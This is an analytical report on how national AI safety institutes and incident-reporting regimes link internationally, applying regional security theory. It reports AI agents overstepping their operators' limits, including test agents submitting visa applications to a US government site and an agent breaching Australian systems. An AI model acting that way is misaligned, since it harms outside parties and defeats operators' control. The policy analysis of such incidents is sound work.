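# How national and regional AI safety regimes link up across regions

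## AI safety regimes and what it means to link them

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, bodies and routines that a country or region uses to test advanced AI and handle AI incidents. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose models, which are used almost everywhere but trained by a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China. Governments started to build these regimes around 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. As of late 2026, most of the larger economies have one in some form. The regimes differ in who does the testing, what companies must report and to whom, and whether any law backs the arrangement. Models can cross borders in seconds, but each regime has authority only within its own borders, so governments have begun to link their regimes, mostly in small ways. What these links can achieve depends first on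 the laws, bodies and routines each regime has.

### Testing and incident handling

Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give a model several hundred computer-security tasks and count how many it completes, or spend weeks trying to persuade it to comply with a dangerous request. An outsider can learn little from the count alone. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out points on which evaluators from ten governments agree. A usable report states the purpose of the test, the methods and the reasons for them, the uncertainty, and how hard the evaluators worked to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation). Elicitation matters most for comparing results, because the same model can fail a task on a bare prompt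 and complete it with better instructions or software tools.

Much of this work depends on access that only the developer can grant. In May 2026 the US testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency.)

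AI safety institutes do this for governments. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain's institute has "Security" in its title, France's is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and the American institute's name no longer includes "safety" or "AI".

An AI safety regime also includes incident handling. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, though laws differ on which events count. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives one detailed definition of a "control incident". This is an event in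 which an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on its own, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases where an agent obeys an attacker's hidden command, because the agencies treat that action as instructed.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes a case that illustrates the difference. Between May and August 2026, test agents belonging to the developer Anthropic submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that no agency system had been compromised,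 so a security team watching for intruders might have had nothing to report.

The meaning of "incident" varies even within one agency. Two weeks after the October document, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that counts attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse as incidents. The control-incident definition largely excludes these events. A foreign government that received an American incident report would need to ask which meaning applied.

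Handling an incident also involves three activities that are easily confused. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates them by timing and direction. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually one-way, sent after the event and within a deadline. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it while the event is still under way. The Forum warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the capacity to respond. It has an interest in saying this because its members would bear the reporting duties, but the warning is sound, since an authority can receive a perfect report and have nobody who can act on it.

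### The main regimes in late 2026

The European Union, South Korea and China have laws that cover developers' testing of their own models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission that can also run its own tests. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to assess risks, keep a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An AI Safety Institute inside a state research laboratory does the South Korean government's testing.

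Companies in China test their AI under rules from the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), which also receives legally required reports of cybersecurity incidents. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the CAC has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. They add that China has no central testing institute. The CAC shares supervision with the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Many of the people with the deepest technical skill work in private research institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models.

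The American testing body has been renamed twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until shortly before autumn 2026. Its official name is now CAISSI, as NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms. The latest change follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. In American documents of this period, the two terms therefore mean the same thing, and "super intelligence" does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

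CAISSI tests by voluntary agreement with developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to establish the centre in law, which a House committee advanced in June 2026. The centre had no statute of its own at that time. Its mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, which is awkward because other countries' institutes would need it as a partner. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

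US companies can report AI incidents to several federal bodies. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that under the October guidance, cybersecurity reports already required by law go to CISA, and companies may volunteer reports of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to a centre at the NSA. On 9 October, a White House task force announced that every AI company had an obligation to disclose incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, points out that the announcement named no penalty or means of enforcement. According to MeriTalk, the task force was still considering mandatory reporting eight days later. Lee and Hedlin find no federal law or rule that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, though some states have passed such laws. Reporting safety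 incidents at the federal level therefore appears to remain voluntary, though political pressure to do so is growing.

Elsewhere, testing is usually voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release with the developers' consent, and no AI-specific statute requires companies to report incidents to it. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes evaluation guides and works with companies by agreement. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the Japanese government look into harmful cases but contains no penalties and no general duty to report such cases. Singapore's institute, based at a university, develops testing methods that companies can choose to adopt, while incident reports go to sector regulators and the cybersecurity agency under older laws. India's institute works through partner universities and cannot compel a test, but the law requires cyber incidents, including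 attacks on AI systems, to be reported promptly to CERT-In, the national cyber response team.

Regional bodies outside Europe have even less in place. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary guide to AI governance, and the African Union has a continental AI strategy, both from 2024. Neither document appoints anyone to test AI systems or receive incident reports, so both tasks stay with member governments.

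Two linked regimes can exchange only the information that each collects at home and is free to share. An institute that tests with a developer's consent sees only what the developer agrees to show it, holds that information on the agreed terms, and usually needs the developer's consent to pass a result abroad as well. For a regulator with statutory powers, the law that lets it collect information commonly restricts where that information may go.

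### One model, three countries

Suppose a company trains a model in one country, a cloud provider runs it on servers in a second, and an agent built on it damages a hospital's records in a third. The first country's institute may have tested the model and may know its weaknesses, and its government can put pressure on the developer. The second country has jurisdiction over the servers, so it can obtain the logs and have the model shut down. The third country's government knows that harm has occurred, but it may not know which model was involved or that a tester abroad saw the same behaviour months earlier. Each government needs information or powers that the others hold. Escalation, the decision to pass an incident from national handling to other governments, requires someone to know whom to tell, in what terms and with what legal cover.

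OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by one of its agents, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that four American developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author co-founded a security company and argues for the kind of defences such companies sell, so his own higher estimate of more than 80 deserves some caution, but the 84-day delay is harder to dismiss. The American guidance is written for organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents, not for an overseas government department that another organisation's agent breaks into.

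Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy anywhere. Even the second country need not be involved, and there may be no host to contact. Lee and Hedlin observe that the developer also sees much less of how people use the model.

Another worry is what companies do before any harm occurs. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University (UNU), argues in UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's audits too heavy will move their work to a country with lighter ones, making avoidance of safety rules a competitive advantage. Marwala adds that large firms can pay lawyers to satisfy dozens of regimes, while small ones cannot. The second claim is easier to believe. Marwala supports the first with an analogy to merchants who landed their cargo down the coast to escape a king's tax, but gives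 no example of an AI developer that has relocated to escape a test. Since most testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes it can often decline without moving.

### Six degrees of linkage

Linkage is a standing arrangement by which one regime uses, or acts on, what another produces. A single telephone call in a crisis doesn't count, because it isn't a standing arrangement. Nor does one-sided study of a foreign model, because it doesn't draw on another regime's work. For example, CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the company released its weights, and needed nothing from any Chinese authority to do it. Linkage comes in degrees, from arrangements that require little of the regimes involved to those that require a lot.

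1. Contact. Each side names people whom the other can call, and they meet on a schedule. This barely meets the definition, since all that each side uses is the other's attention. The cost is staff time and a little deniability: once the number exists, failing to ring it is a decision that somebody has to defend.
2. Common vocabulary. Both sides mean the same events when they write "incident" or "near miss" to each other. Each gives up the freedom to draw the line where it suits. A government that leaves out behaviour provoked by an attacker, as the American agencies do for control incidents, must start counting it for its partner or talk the partner out of it.
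3. Shared methods. Both test with the same tasks, settings and scoring. Each gives up some favoured methods of its own, and the content of the tests becomes known to more people, which raises the chance that it leaks into the material on which developers train.
4. Exchange of confidential results. Each sends the other findings that it does not publish, for instance on an unreleased model. It loses sole control of a secret, and often the secret belongs to the developer. Canada's institute, whose paper AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, favours openness about purpose and method but would withhold details such as data on chemical or biological hazards and ways round a model's safeguards. Those details are frequently what a partner most wants.
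5. Mutual recognition. Each accepts the other's test or finding in place of its own. It gives up the second look, so that one institute's mistake becomes two countries' mistake.
6. Joint response. The two act together on a live incident. One government might order a data centre to cut off an agent because the other has traced an attack to it. Each gives up part of its discretion over when to act and whether to act at all, and puts its powers over domestic companies at the service of a foreign finding.

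The degrees of linkage are ordered by how demanding they are, but countries need not move through them in sequence. Two rivals could promise to warn each other about a runaway AI agent without sharing any test methods. The same two governments can also link their testing and incident handling to different degrees, so a claim that two regimes "cooperate on AI safety" is not very informative without details of which parts they link and how closely.

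### One model tested twice

Several related terms are often used in place of "linkage", and an example can distinguish them. In this example, a company wants to release a model in countries A and B. A's institute tests the model on 200 computer-security tasks, and it completes 60, or 30 per cent. A restricts public access to any model that scores above 25 per cent, while B's limit is 40 per cent.

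Harmonisation means making the rules the same. If B lowers its limit to 25 per cent, the company faces one standard. The two regimes would still not be linked if their institutes tested in private and shared no information with each other.

Interoperability is the ability of different rules to work together without being made the same. For example, B keeps its limit of 40 but accepts a report in A's format, so the company can prepare one file and submit it to both. Interoperability is a property of the rules, and it may exist for years without anyone using it.

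Two regimes can be linked without either changing its limits. Linkage begins when regime A's institute sends regime B its evaluation result under a standing arrangement and B's evaluators use it. For example, they might rerun only 50 of the 200 tasks and spend the time saved on questions A did not examine.

Under mutual recognition B runs no test, and the outcome depends on whether it recognises A's test or A's finding. If B recognises the test, it accepts the figure of 30 per cent, applies its own limit of 40 and allows the model, while A restricts it. If B recognises the finding, it restricts the model too, in effect adopting A's limit. Recognising only the test is risky because the result depends on elicitation. If B's evaluators had allowed the model ten attempts at each task, it might have completed 90 of the 200, or 45 per cent, which is over B's limit, and B would have restricted it.

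This is a reason not to move to mutual recognition early. UNU considers a single global regulator unlikely and instead proposes interoperability, with mutual recognition of core safety standards. It cites standard shipping containers and the Basel Accords on bank regulation as precedents. The container comparison is too favorable, because a container's length can be measured the same way in every port, whereas AI evaluators still list basic matters as unsettled, including what information to share and how to test a whole system as opposed to the model inside it. If two institutes measure differently, recognizing each other's results would spread the disagreement and hide it.

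### Pairs and hubs

The number of links matters as well as their depth. If each of n regimes links directly with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links, because each regime has n − 1 partners and each link joins two regimes. Ten members, the size of the institutes' existing international network, need 45 links. Twenty-four members would need 276, more than six times as many links for 2.4 times the membership.

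If every member links only to a central hub, n members need n links, or n − 1 if one of them serves as the hub. With a separate hub, that is 35 fewer links than the pairwise scheme for ten members and 252 fewer for twenty-four. The gap grows with each new member, because an eleventh would have to negotiate with ten partners in the pairwise scheme but only one in the hub scheme. The difference hardly matters for contact, since a list of names is easy to maintain. But for sharing confidential results, each link requires a legal agreement, a secure channel and people cleared to use it, and small institutes could not staff the 276 links that twenty-four members would need in the pairwise scheme.

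Arrangements in between are possible. If 24 states were grouped into four regions of six states each, every state could link to its regional hub, and the four hubs could link to one another. This would take 30 links, 24 between states and hubs and six between hubs, but a report from a state in one region to a state in another would pass through both regional hubs.

A hub reduces the number of links members need but makes them all depend on it. In a group of ten where every member is linked to every other, losing one member removes nine links and leaves the other nine members connected by the remaining 36. If the ten are linked only through an outside hub, losing the hub removes all ten links and leaves no members connected. The hub also sees everything members share through it, so a single breach exposes every member's secrets, and it decides what to forward and how fast. Two governments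 that trust each other can exchange what they like, but a hub that serves ten must either limit sharing to what the most cautious member will accept or keep separate lists of who may see what, which brings back much of the complexity it was meant to remove.

A hub that tests AI models for other countries can fail, even if it stays open, when others cut off its access to those models. Britain is the obvious candidate for such a role. It coordinates the institutes' network in 2026, and its prime minister told the United Nations General Assembly that he wants the country to be an "honest broker" for global AI standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The same article reports that Washington had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, and that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude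 Mythos 5.1. The Trump administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October carried in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. British access had never rested on law, so the institute could lose it without any change in British law or in its evaluators' skill. Any country that relied on British results would have lost them too, even though it had no part in the request.

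## What regional security theory predicts

Regional security complex theory explains why states worry mostly about their neighbours and how outside powers enter a region's affairs. Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, introduced it in 1983. Buzan and Wæver (2003) present the developed version in *Security complexes*, a chapter of their book *Regions and Powers*. They offer it as a way to analyse, and to some extent anticipate, events within any region.

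A link between AI safety regimes depends on relations between governments as well as on compatible tests, as Britain learned when the US government asked American developers to withhold their models. Regional security theory is about which governments trust and fear one another, so it might help to explain which regimes link up. No published study appears to have applied it to AI safety regimes. Buzan and Wæver had wars, alliances and border disputes in mind, so any prediction about AI testing extends their work in ways they might not fully accept.

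### Why security worries cluster

Buzan originally defined a security complex as a group of states whose main security concerns are so closely linked that nobody can realistically consider one state's security apart from the others'. Stivachtis, in *A Mediterranean Region?*, describes how Buzan and his co-authors revised this definition in 1998. The new version refers to "units" instead of states, which can include companies, stateless nations and bodies such as the EU, and it emphasises how these units come to treat something as a threat. Under both definitions, the members are usually neighbours, and nobody can understand or solve their security problems separately.

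Buzan and Wæver (2003), in *Reflections on conceptualising international security*, group states by region because they assume that most types of threat travel more easily over short distances than long ones. Far more armies can cross a land border than an ocean. *Between Global Vulnerabilities and Regional Realities* (Vetrescu, 2024) adds, from later work on regional powers, that most states cannot project force beyond their immediate neighbourhood. Neighbouring states therefore watch one another, and their security concerns become hard to separate.

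A complex ends where this mutual concern drops off. Israel and Syria belong to one complex because each shapes the other's security policy. Israel and Pakistan pay each other much less attention, which suggests a boundary between them. The pattern can exist without states recognising it, and as Stivachtis notes, states usually see the threats they face more clearly than the threats they pose.

Buzan adds patterns of amity and enmity to explain whether neighbours cooperate or fight, because distance does not determine this. Amity ranges from real friendship to an expectation of protection or support, enmity consists of suspicion and fear, and a broad band of indifference lies between them. Buzan thinks old friendships and hatreds last much longer than a strict balance-of-power theorist would expect, since that theorist would predict that states change friends whenever power shifts. Greece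 and Turkey are an example of this persistence.

These definitions make it circular to predict weak links between regions. If a region is defined as a set of states with strong ties inside and weak ties outside, the prediction is true whatever happens. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the regions from other evidence, such as alliances, border disputes and military planning, before checking whether links between AI safety regimes follow the same lines.

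### Outside powers and insulator states

Great powers can act in regions far from their own, usually through penetration, which means entering a region's security affairs by aligning with states there. Local rivalries often give them the opportunity. During the Cold War, Pakistan sought American support against India, and India moved closer to the Soviet Union, but the quarrel was still between India and Pakistan. Vetrescu describes a similar pattern in cybersecurity in Eastern Europe, where the United States supplies expertise and training to states worried about Russia, partly through NATO, which has a cyber defence centre in Estonia and runs joint exercises.

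Overlay is much heavier than penetration. An outside power moves in so forcefully, normally with large numbers of troops, that it suppresses the region's own security dynamics. The usual example is Cold War Europe, where the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union pushed older European rivalries into the background. The line between penetration and overlay can be hard to draw. Stivachtis, for example, finds a significant degree of overlay in the Mediterranean, although local conflicts there clearly continue.

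It is also difficult to decide which states belong to a region. Paul's *International Relations Theory and Regional Transformation* allows that a great power active in a region may be part of its security complex. If so, the United States could belong to Europe's complex, and a link between the American and British institutes would lie within one region instead of between two. An analyst who decided this after seeing the evidence could make almost any link fit the theory, so it is safer to decide in advance to treat the United States as a North American power that penetrates Europe and Asia.

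Insulator states sit between neighbouring complexes and typically keep the affairs of the two regions apart. Turkey, between Europe and the Middle East, is the standard case. An insulator is nearly the opposite of a go-between state, which several camps trust to carry methods, findings or messages between them. However, Stivachtis says that an insulator may face both ways and may or may not link the complexes on either side, so the theory leaves room for go-betweens but gives little reason to expect them.

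### How complexes change

Three components of a complex matter for judging change: which states are in it and how they differ, who is friendly or hostile to whom, and how power is distributed among the main members. If these stay roughly the same, the outcome counts as maintenance under the theory, even if governments fall and treaties come and go.

Internal transformation changes a security complex's components but not its outer boundary. It can result from political integration, a decisive shift in power, or a lasting reconciliation between old enemies. External transformation moves the boundary. The Baltic states, once part of the Soviet Union, now belong to the EU and NATO, and Vetrescu places them in the Western European complex. Stivachtis argues that energy disputes in the eastern Mediterranean are dissolving the boundary between the European and Middle Eastern complexes by tying Greece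 and Turkey to Egypt, Israel and their neighbours.

Regional security theory predicts long periods of stability and occasional restructuring. It includes no mechanism by which two governments that share a little this year would share slightly more next year, so it doesn't support the claim that AI safety regimes link up gradually.

### Securitisation

Buzan and his colleagues see threats as partly the product of securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list its parts: someone with standing declares a threat, something valued is in danger, an audience accepts the claim, and the government may then do what ordinary politics would not allow. Success depends on persuasion, so a minister can securitise a fairly harmless technology,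 and a dangerous one can go without the label for years.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found that officials talked about AI in two ways. Threat language names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and calls for precaution and better regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order used mostly risk language. The sample is small and covers only one country. It also predates the AI incidents of 2026, so the balance may have changed since.

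The distinction between threat and risk language affects linkage. Threat language can justify secrecy, and a government that treats its test results as a weapon against an adversary will hesitate to send them abroad. Risk language justifies safety margins and routine supervision, which are easier to share. Guo and Zhang (2026) go further and argue that the United States, the EU and China use the same safety vocabulary while governing fundamentally different objects.

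Securitisation can also work on a larger scale, called macrosecuritisation, in which humanity as a whole is seen as in danger and many national worries are treated as parts of one global threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find this framing mainly among technical and scientific organisations, and they warn that competition between states can undermine the coordination it calls for. If governments sincerely adopted this framing for AI, regional boundaries would matter much less, because every state would share the same main worry.

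### Security communities and trust in stages

A separate body of work explains how governments come to trust each other. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Karl Deutsch and his colleagues described a security community as a group of people so integrated that they have real assurance that they will settle their disputes without force. Its members may merge under one government or, like the United States and Canada, stay independent. Deutsch emphasised transactions such as trade, travel and correspondence, which make each side's behaviour more predictable to the other.

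Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett turned this into an account of stages in *Security Communities* (1998). First, a development such as a common threat or a new technology gives governments a reason to coordinate. In the nascent phase they meet, trade and set up organisations that can check whether each side keeps its promises. In the ascendant phase contacts grow denser, military cooperation tightens and fear declines. By the mature phase the members can hardly imagine fighting one another. Trust grows throughout because people in each government learn from repeated dealings, and the organisations give them more occasions to do so.

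In AI testing, the process might begin with two institutes agreeing on what counts as a completed task. They run the same test on the same public model and get matching results. One then sends the other a confidential result, and it doesn't leak. After several such exchanges, an evaluator might check only a sample of the other institute's test instead of repeating all of it.

The analogy is limited because Deutsch, Adler and Barnett were explaining why some states stop expecting war with each other. Britain and Japan do not expect to fight, but that doesn't mean either would trust the other with an American developer's secrets, or trust it to run a test properly and keep the result to itself.

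Regional security complex theory places regions on a range from open rivalry to friendly security communities. Vetrescu quotes Buzan and Wæver's observation that the most mature communities deliberately pool their security concerns rather than simply forget them. The theory can therefore describe a friendly region well enough, but explaining how it became friendly requires the work of Deutsch, Adler and Barnett.

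### Five predictions about linkage

Applying this theory to AI safety regimes relies on several premises. Governments put most effort into the dangers that worry them most, and these usually involve neighbours because most threats travel more easily over short distances. Linking two regimes is one way to manage a shared danger. Any link that goes beyond contact also requires one government to rely on another's honesty and competence, which is easier when relations have long been friendly. Only great powers have strong security interests in several regions. Both power and old loyalties tend to change slowly.

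Together these premises yield five predictions:

1. Links form first and deepest within regions. Friendly neighbours have more dangers in common and more trust, so they should reach the exchange of confidential results or mutual recognition before distant governments do. The prediction does not cover hostile neighbours, who may worry about each other constantly and share nothing. It fails if the deepest links mostly join governments in different regions while friendly neighbours stop at contact.
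2. Links between regions run through great powers or a few go-between states. A mid-sized government in South America has little security reason to approach one in South-East Asia, but a great power may have partners in both places. The prediction fails if many ordinary states build direct links across regions.
3. Links between regions stay narrow in subject and weak in obligation. Concern falls at the edge of a region, so only a few dangers are serious enough to justify cooperation beyond it, and governments will avoid binding promises about the rest. A binding agreement between regions that covered testing and incident handling in general would be strong evidence against this.
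4. Links change slowly unless the wider power structure shifts. A new government or a single incident should make little difference, while the rise or withdrawal of a great power could make a lot. The prediction fails if links quickly deepen or collapse while power and friendships stay much as they were.
5. Rivals link last, and only to avoid disaster. Each suspects that the other will exploit whatever it learns, so they cooperate only where silence is more dangerous. The prediction fails if rivals share routine test results before friendly governments do, or link mainly for commercial gain.

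Rivals might accept a telephone line but refuse to exchange test results because the two links differ in how much they help the other side. Let p be the yearly chance that a link prevents a disaster, D the damage the disaster would do to one side, and a the cost to that side of any advantage the link gives its rival. The link is worth having if pD is greater than a. Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 1 per cent and D is $200 billion, so pD is $2 billion a year. A list of telephone numbers gives the rival almost nothing, so it is well worth sharing. A file on the weaknesses of an unreleased model might cost its owner $5 billion in lost advantage, so it is not worth sharing. Between friends, a is lower for the same file because one side's gain is less of a loss to the other. The fifth prediction therefore concerns the degree of linkage as well as its timing.

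The theory's texts support some of these predictions much better than others. The expectation that links form first within regions follows almost directly from the premise about distance, and the role of great powers follows from penetration. The prediction that links between regions will be narrow and weak fits the idea that a boundary marks relative indifference, although the texts contain little about legal obligation. The nature of enmity explains why rivals would link last, but the claim that they link "only to avoid disaster" owes more to the history of arms control. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

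The theory offers less support for go-between states, because insulators, the states that lie between regional security complexes, mostly keep those complexes apart. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) does present South Korea, Singapore and India as brokers between competing approaches to AI governance, but its argument is about bargaining under uncertainty and does not draw on security complex theory.

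Regional security complex theory gives the least support to the word "gradual". It supports the claim that links stay as they are until something large changes. The idea of a steady climb from common vocabulary to shared methods and then to confidential exchange comes from the literature on security communities. A link that didn't move beyond contact in ten years would favor regional security complex theory, while one that deepened every year or two without any shift in power would favor the security communities account.

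### The objection from distance

An AI model reaches a distant country as easily as a near one, most obviously when its weights are public. An agent that escapes its limits moves through network connections and uses stolen passwords, so physical distance makes no practical difference. The breach in Australia by one of OpenAI's agents, for example, crossed the Pacific. If AI threats do not weaken with distance, the theory's first premise fails for AI.

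Buzan and Wæver anticipated a milder form of this objection. They argued that their logic had survived several centuries of technology that made distant places easier to reach. But ships, aircraft and missiles only made distance matter less, and a long-range missile still costs far more than a short-range one. Copying a file across the world costs practically nothing extra. The theory's users also concede that it fits some subjects badly. Stivachtis observes that economic relations depend much less on proximity than military and political ones do. This is relevant to AI because most advanced AI reaches other countries as a commercial product.

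A defender of the theory can reply that the remedies, such as courts, police powers, data-protection law and habits of official cooperation, still cluster by region even if the threats do not. Two EU members share a regulator, a legal framework and decades of dealings between officials, so they can exchange a confidential test result more easily than either could send one to Brazil. Vetrescu gives a parallel from computer security, where the EU's NIS2 directive draws eastern members and candidate countries into a common set of rules.

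The reply is good, but it changes the theory by explaining the pattern through institutions instead of threats. The argument then works best where regional institutions are strong, which largely means Europe. ASEAN's voluntary guide and the African Union's strategy give their members no comparable legal basis for sharing secrets. Governments also trust partners outside their own regions. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intelligence for decades, although they lie in North America, Europe and the Pacific. A government choosing a partner for confidential AI tests may care more about a record of keeping secrets than about a common border.

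### Evidence from cyber conflict

Scholars have long disagreed about whether cyber threats, which also ignore distance, form regional patterns. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) recorded 110 cyber incidents and 45 wider cyber disputes between rival states. Only 20 of 126 active rivalries, about 16 per cent, involved any cyber conflict, and most of the disputes were regional. This surprised people who expected cyber conflict to be widespread and to ignore borders. However, the regional pattern may partly result from the study's design, because it counted only conflict between rivals, and rivals are very often neighbours.

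Location also appears to affect how states react. A post at Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, reports that regional rivals respond badly to each other's cyber operations, while attacks from outside the region have little effect on relations. China is an exception, because the United States and Japan tended to respond to its operations with diplomacy.

Vetrescu makes the fullest case for a regional cybersecurity complex, using Russia and the former Soviet states. Russian espionage reaches targets around the world, but Russia seems far more willing to disrupt or destroy systems in nearby states than elsewhere, as the theory predicts. In December 2015, attackers disconnected electricity substations in Ukraine and cut power to nearly 225,000 customers for more than six hours, and a more advanced attack on the grid followed a year later. Vetrescu admits that public reporting may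 distort the count, and he concludes that the former Soviet area is too varied to form a single complex.

His own material includes an awkward case. The attackers behind the 2017 NotPetya malware had a regional target, but the malware spread through network connections from a small Ukrainian accounting-software company to the Danish shipping firm Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and even Russian state companies. It caused about $10 billion in damage.

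Johansmeyer, Mott and Nurse, writing in the *RUSI Journal*, object to the word "borderless" because it hides how closely Russia connects cyber security with its territory. Balzacq and Dunn Cavelty (2012) take a more flexible view, arguing that cyber threats can occupy a regional space with boundaries, a network space made of relations, or a space of flows. All three apply to AI. An institute's legal powers stop at a border, a developer's customers form a network, and published weights flow to anyone who wants them. Marton, in *Rethinking Empirical Analysis in Security Studies*, makes a similar criticism from within security studies, faulting the 2003 version of the theory for focusing too much on states and military affairs and for its treatment of space.

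Cyber conflict looks regional largely because attackers choose their targets, and governments mostly have quarrels with nearby states. Deliberate misuse of an AI model by a government could follow the same pattern. A control incident has no such attacker. When an agent exceeds its limits during a test, the victim is whoever owns the system it reaches, and old hostilities don't help predict who that will be. The cyber evidence therefore gives the theory some support on misuse but hardly any on control incidents, where it is most important that a foreign government answer when contacted.

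### Regime complexes as a rival explanation

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, where agreements on farming, patents and biodiversity covered the same seeds. In 2011 Robert Keohane and Victor applied it to climate change. They argued that states with different interests put their effort into different institutions, and that a loose collection of institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive treaty.

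The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects the same for AI. It argues that membership should vary with the issue, governments' interests and skills, and politics. Nearly every state might join a scientific panel, while a few with the right expertise might handle a sensitive technical question. The research review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise finds that AI governance may develop this way instead of under one agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places China's proposed AI organisation within such a regime complex.

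On this account, a government looks for partners who share its problem and can help solve it. Distance matters only if it coincides with interest or skill. The Bennett School (2025), a policy institute at Cambridge, similarly finds that in AI governance more broadly, cooperating on a concrete problem builds trust that talks about abstract principles often fail to produce.

Almost any untidy collection of institutions qualifies as a regime complex, so the label alone predicts very little. Keohane and Victor's emphasis on interests allows more to be predicted, but they did not design their work to forecast links between testing institutes. The Carnegie Endowment also acknowledges that overlapping bodies leave gaps and let a dissatisfied government seek a friendlier forum or create a competing one.

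The two accounts differ on several points that the record can test.

| Question | Regional security complex theory | Regime complex account |
|---|---|---|
| Who links first? | Friendly neighbours | Governments with a common problem and the skill to work on it, wherever they are |
| What joins two regions? | A great power or a few go-between states | Whichever bodies cover the subject, often several at once |
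| Do testing and incident handling have the same partners? | Mostly yes, because trust and fear apply to both | Often no, because the two need different skills and powers |
| What changes a link? | A shift in power, or in long-standing friendship or hostility | A new technical problem, or a change in who can help with it |
| When do rivals link? | Last, and only to avoid disaster | As soon as their interests coincide on a subject |

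Other findings would do little to distinguish the two accounts. Both are compatible with weak obligations, since the regime complex literature also expects governments to rely on non-binding agreements where treaties are too slow. Both also fit close cooperation within Europe, where governments are neighbours and several have capable evaluators. The accounts predict different choices for a government with a skilled institute, a friendly neighbour that has none, and a distant partner whose evaluators work on the same tests. If the government's closest link is with the neighbour, that supports the regional account. If its closest link is with the distant partner and it gives the neighbour only a list of contacts, interest and capability explain the choice better than geography does.

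## Linking the testing of AI models

Nine countries and the European Union coordinate how they test advanced AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members compare methods and sometimes run tests together. Some governments have also signed bilateral agreements that promise more than the Network does. The ten members come from five continents, which fits poorly with the theory that links begin between neighbours.

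### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the agenda included a mission statement, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and the results of a first joint test.

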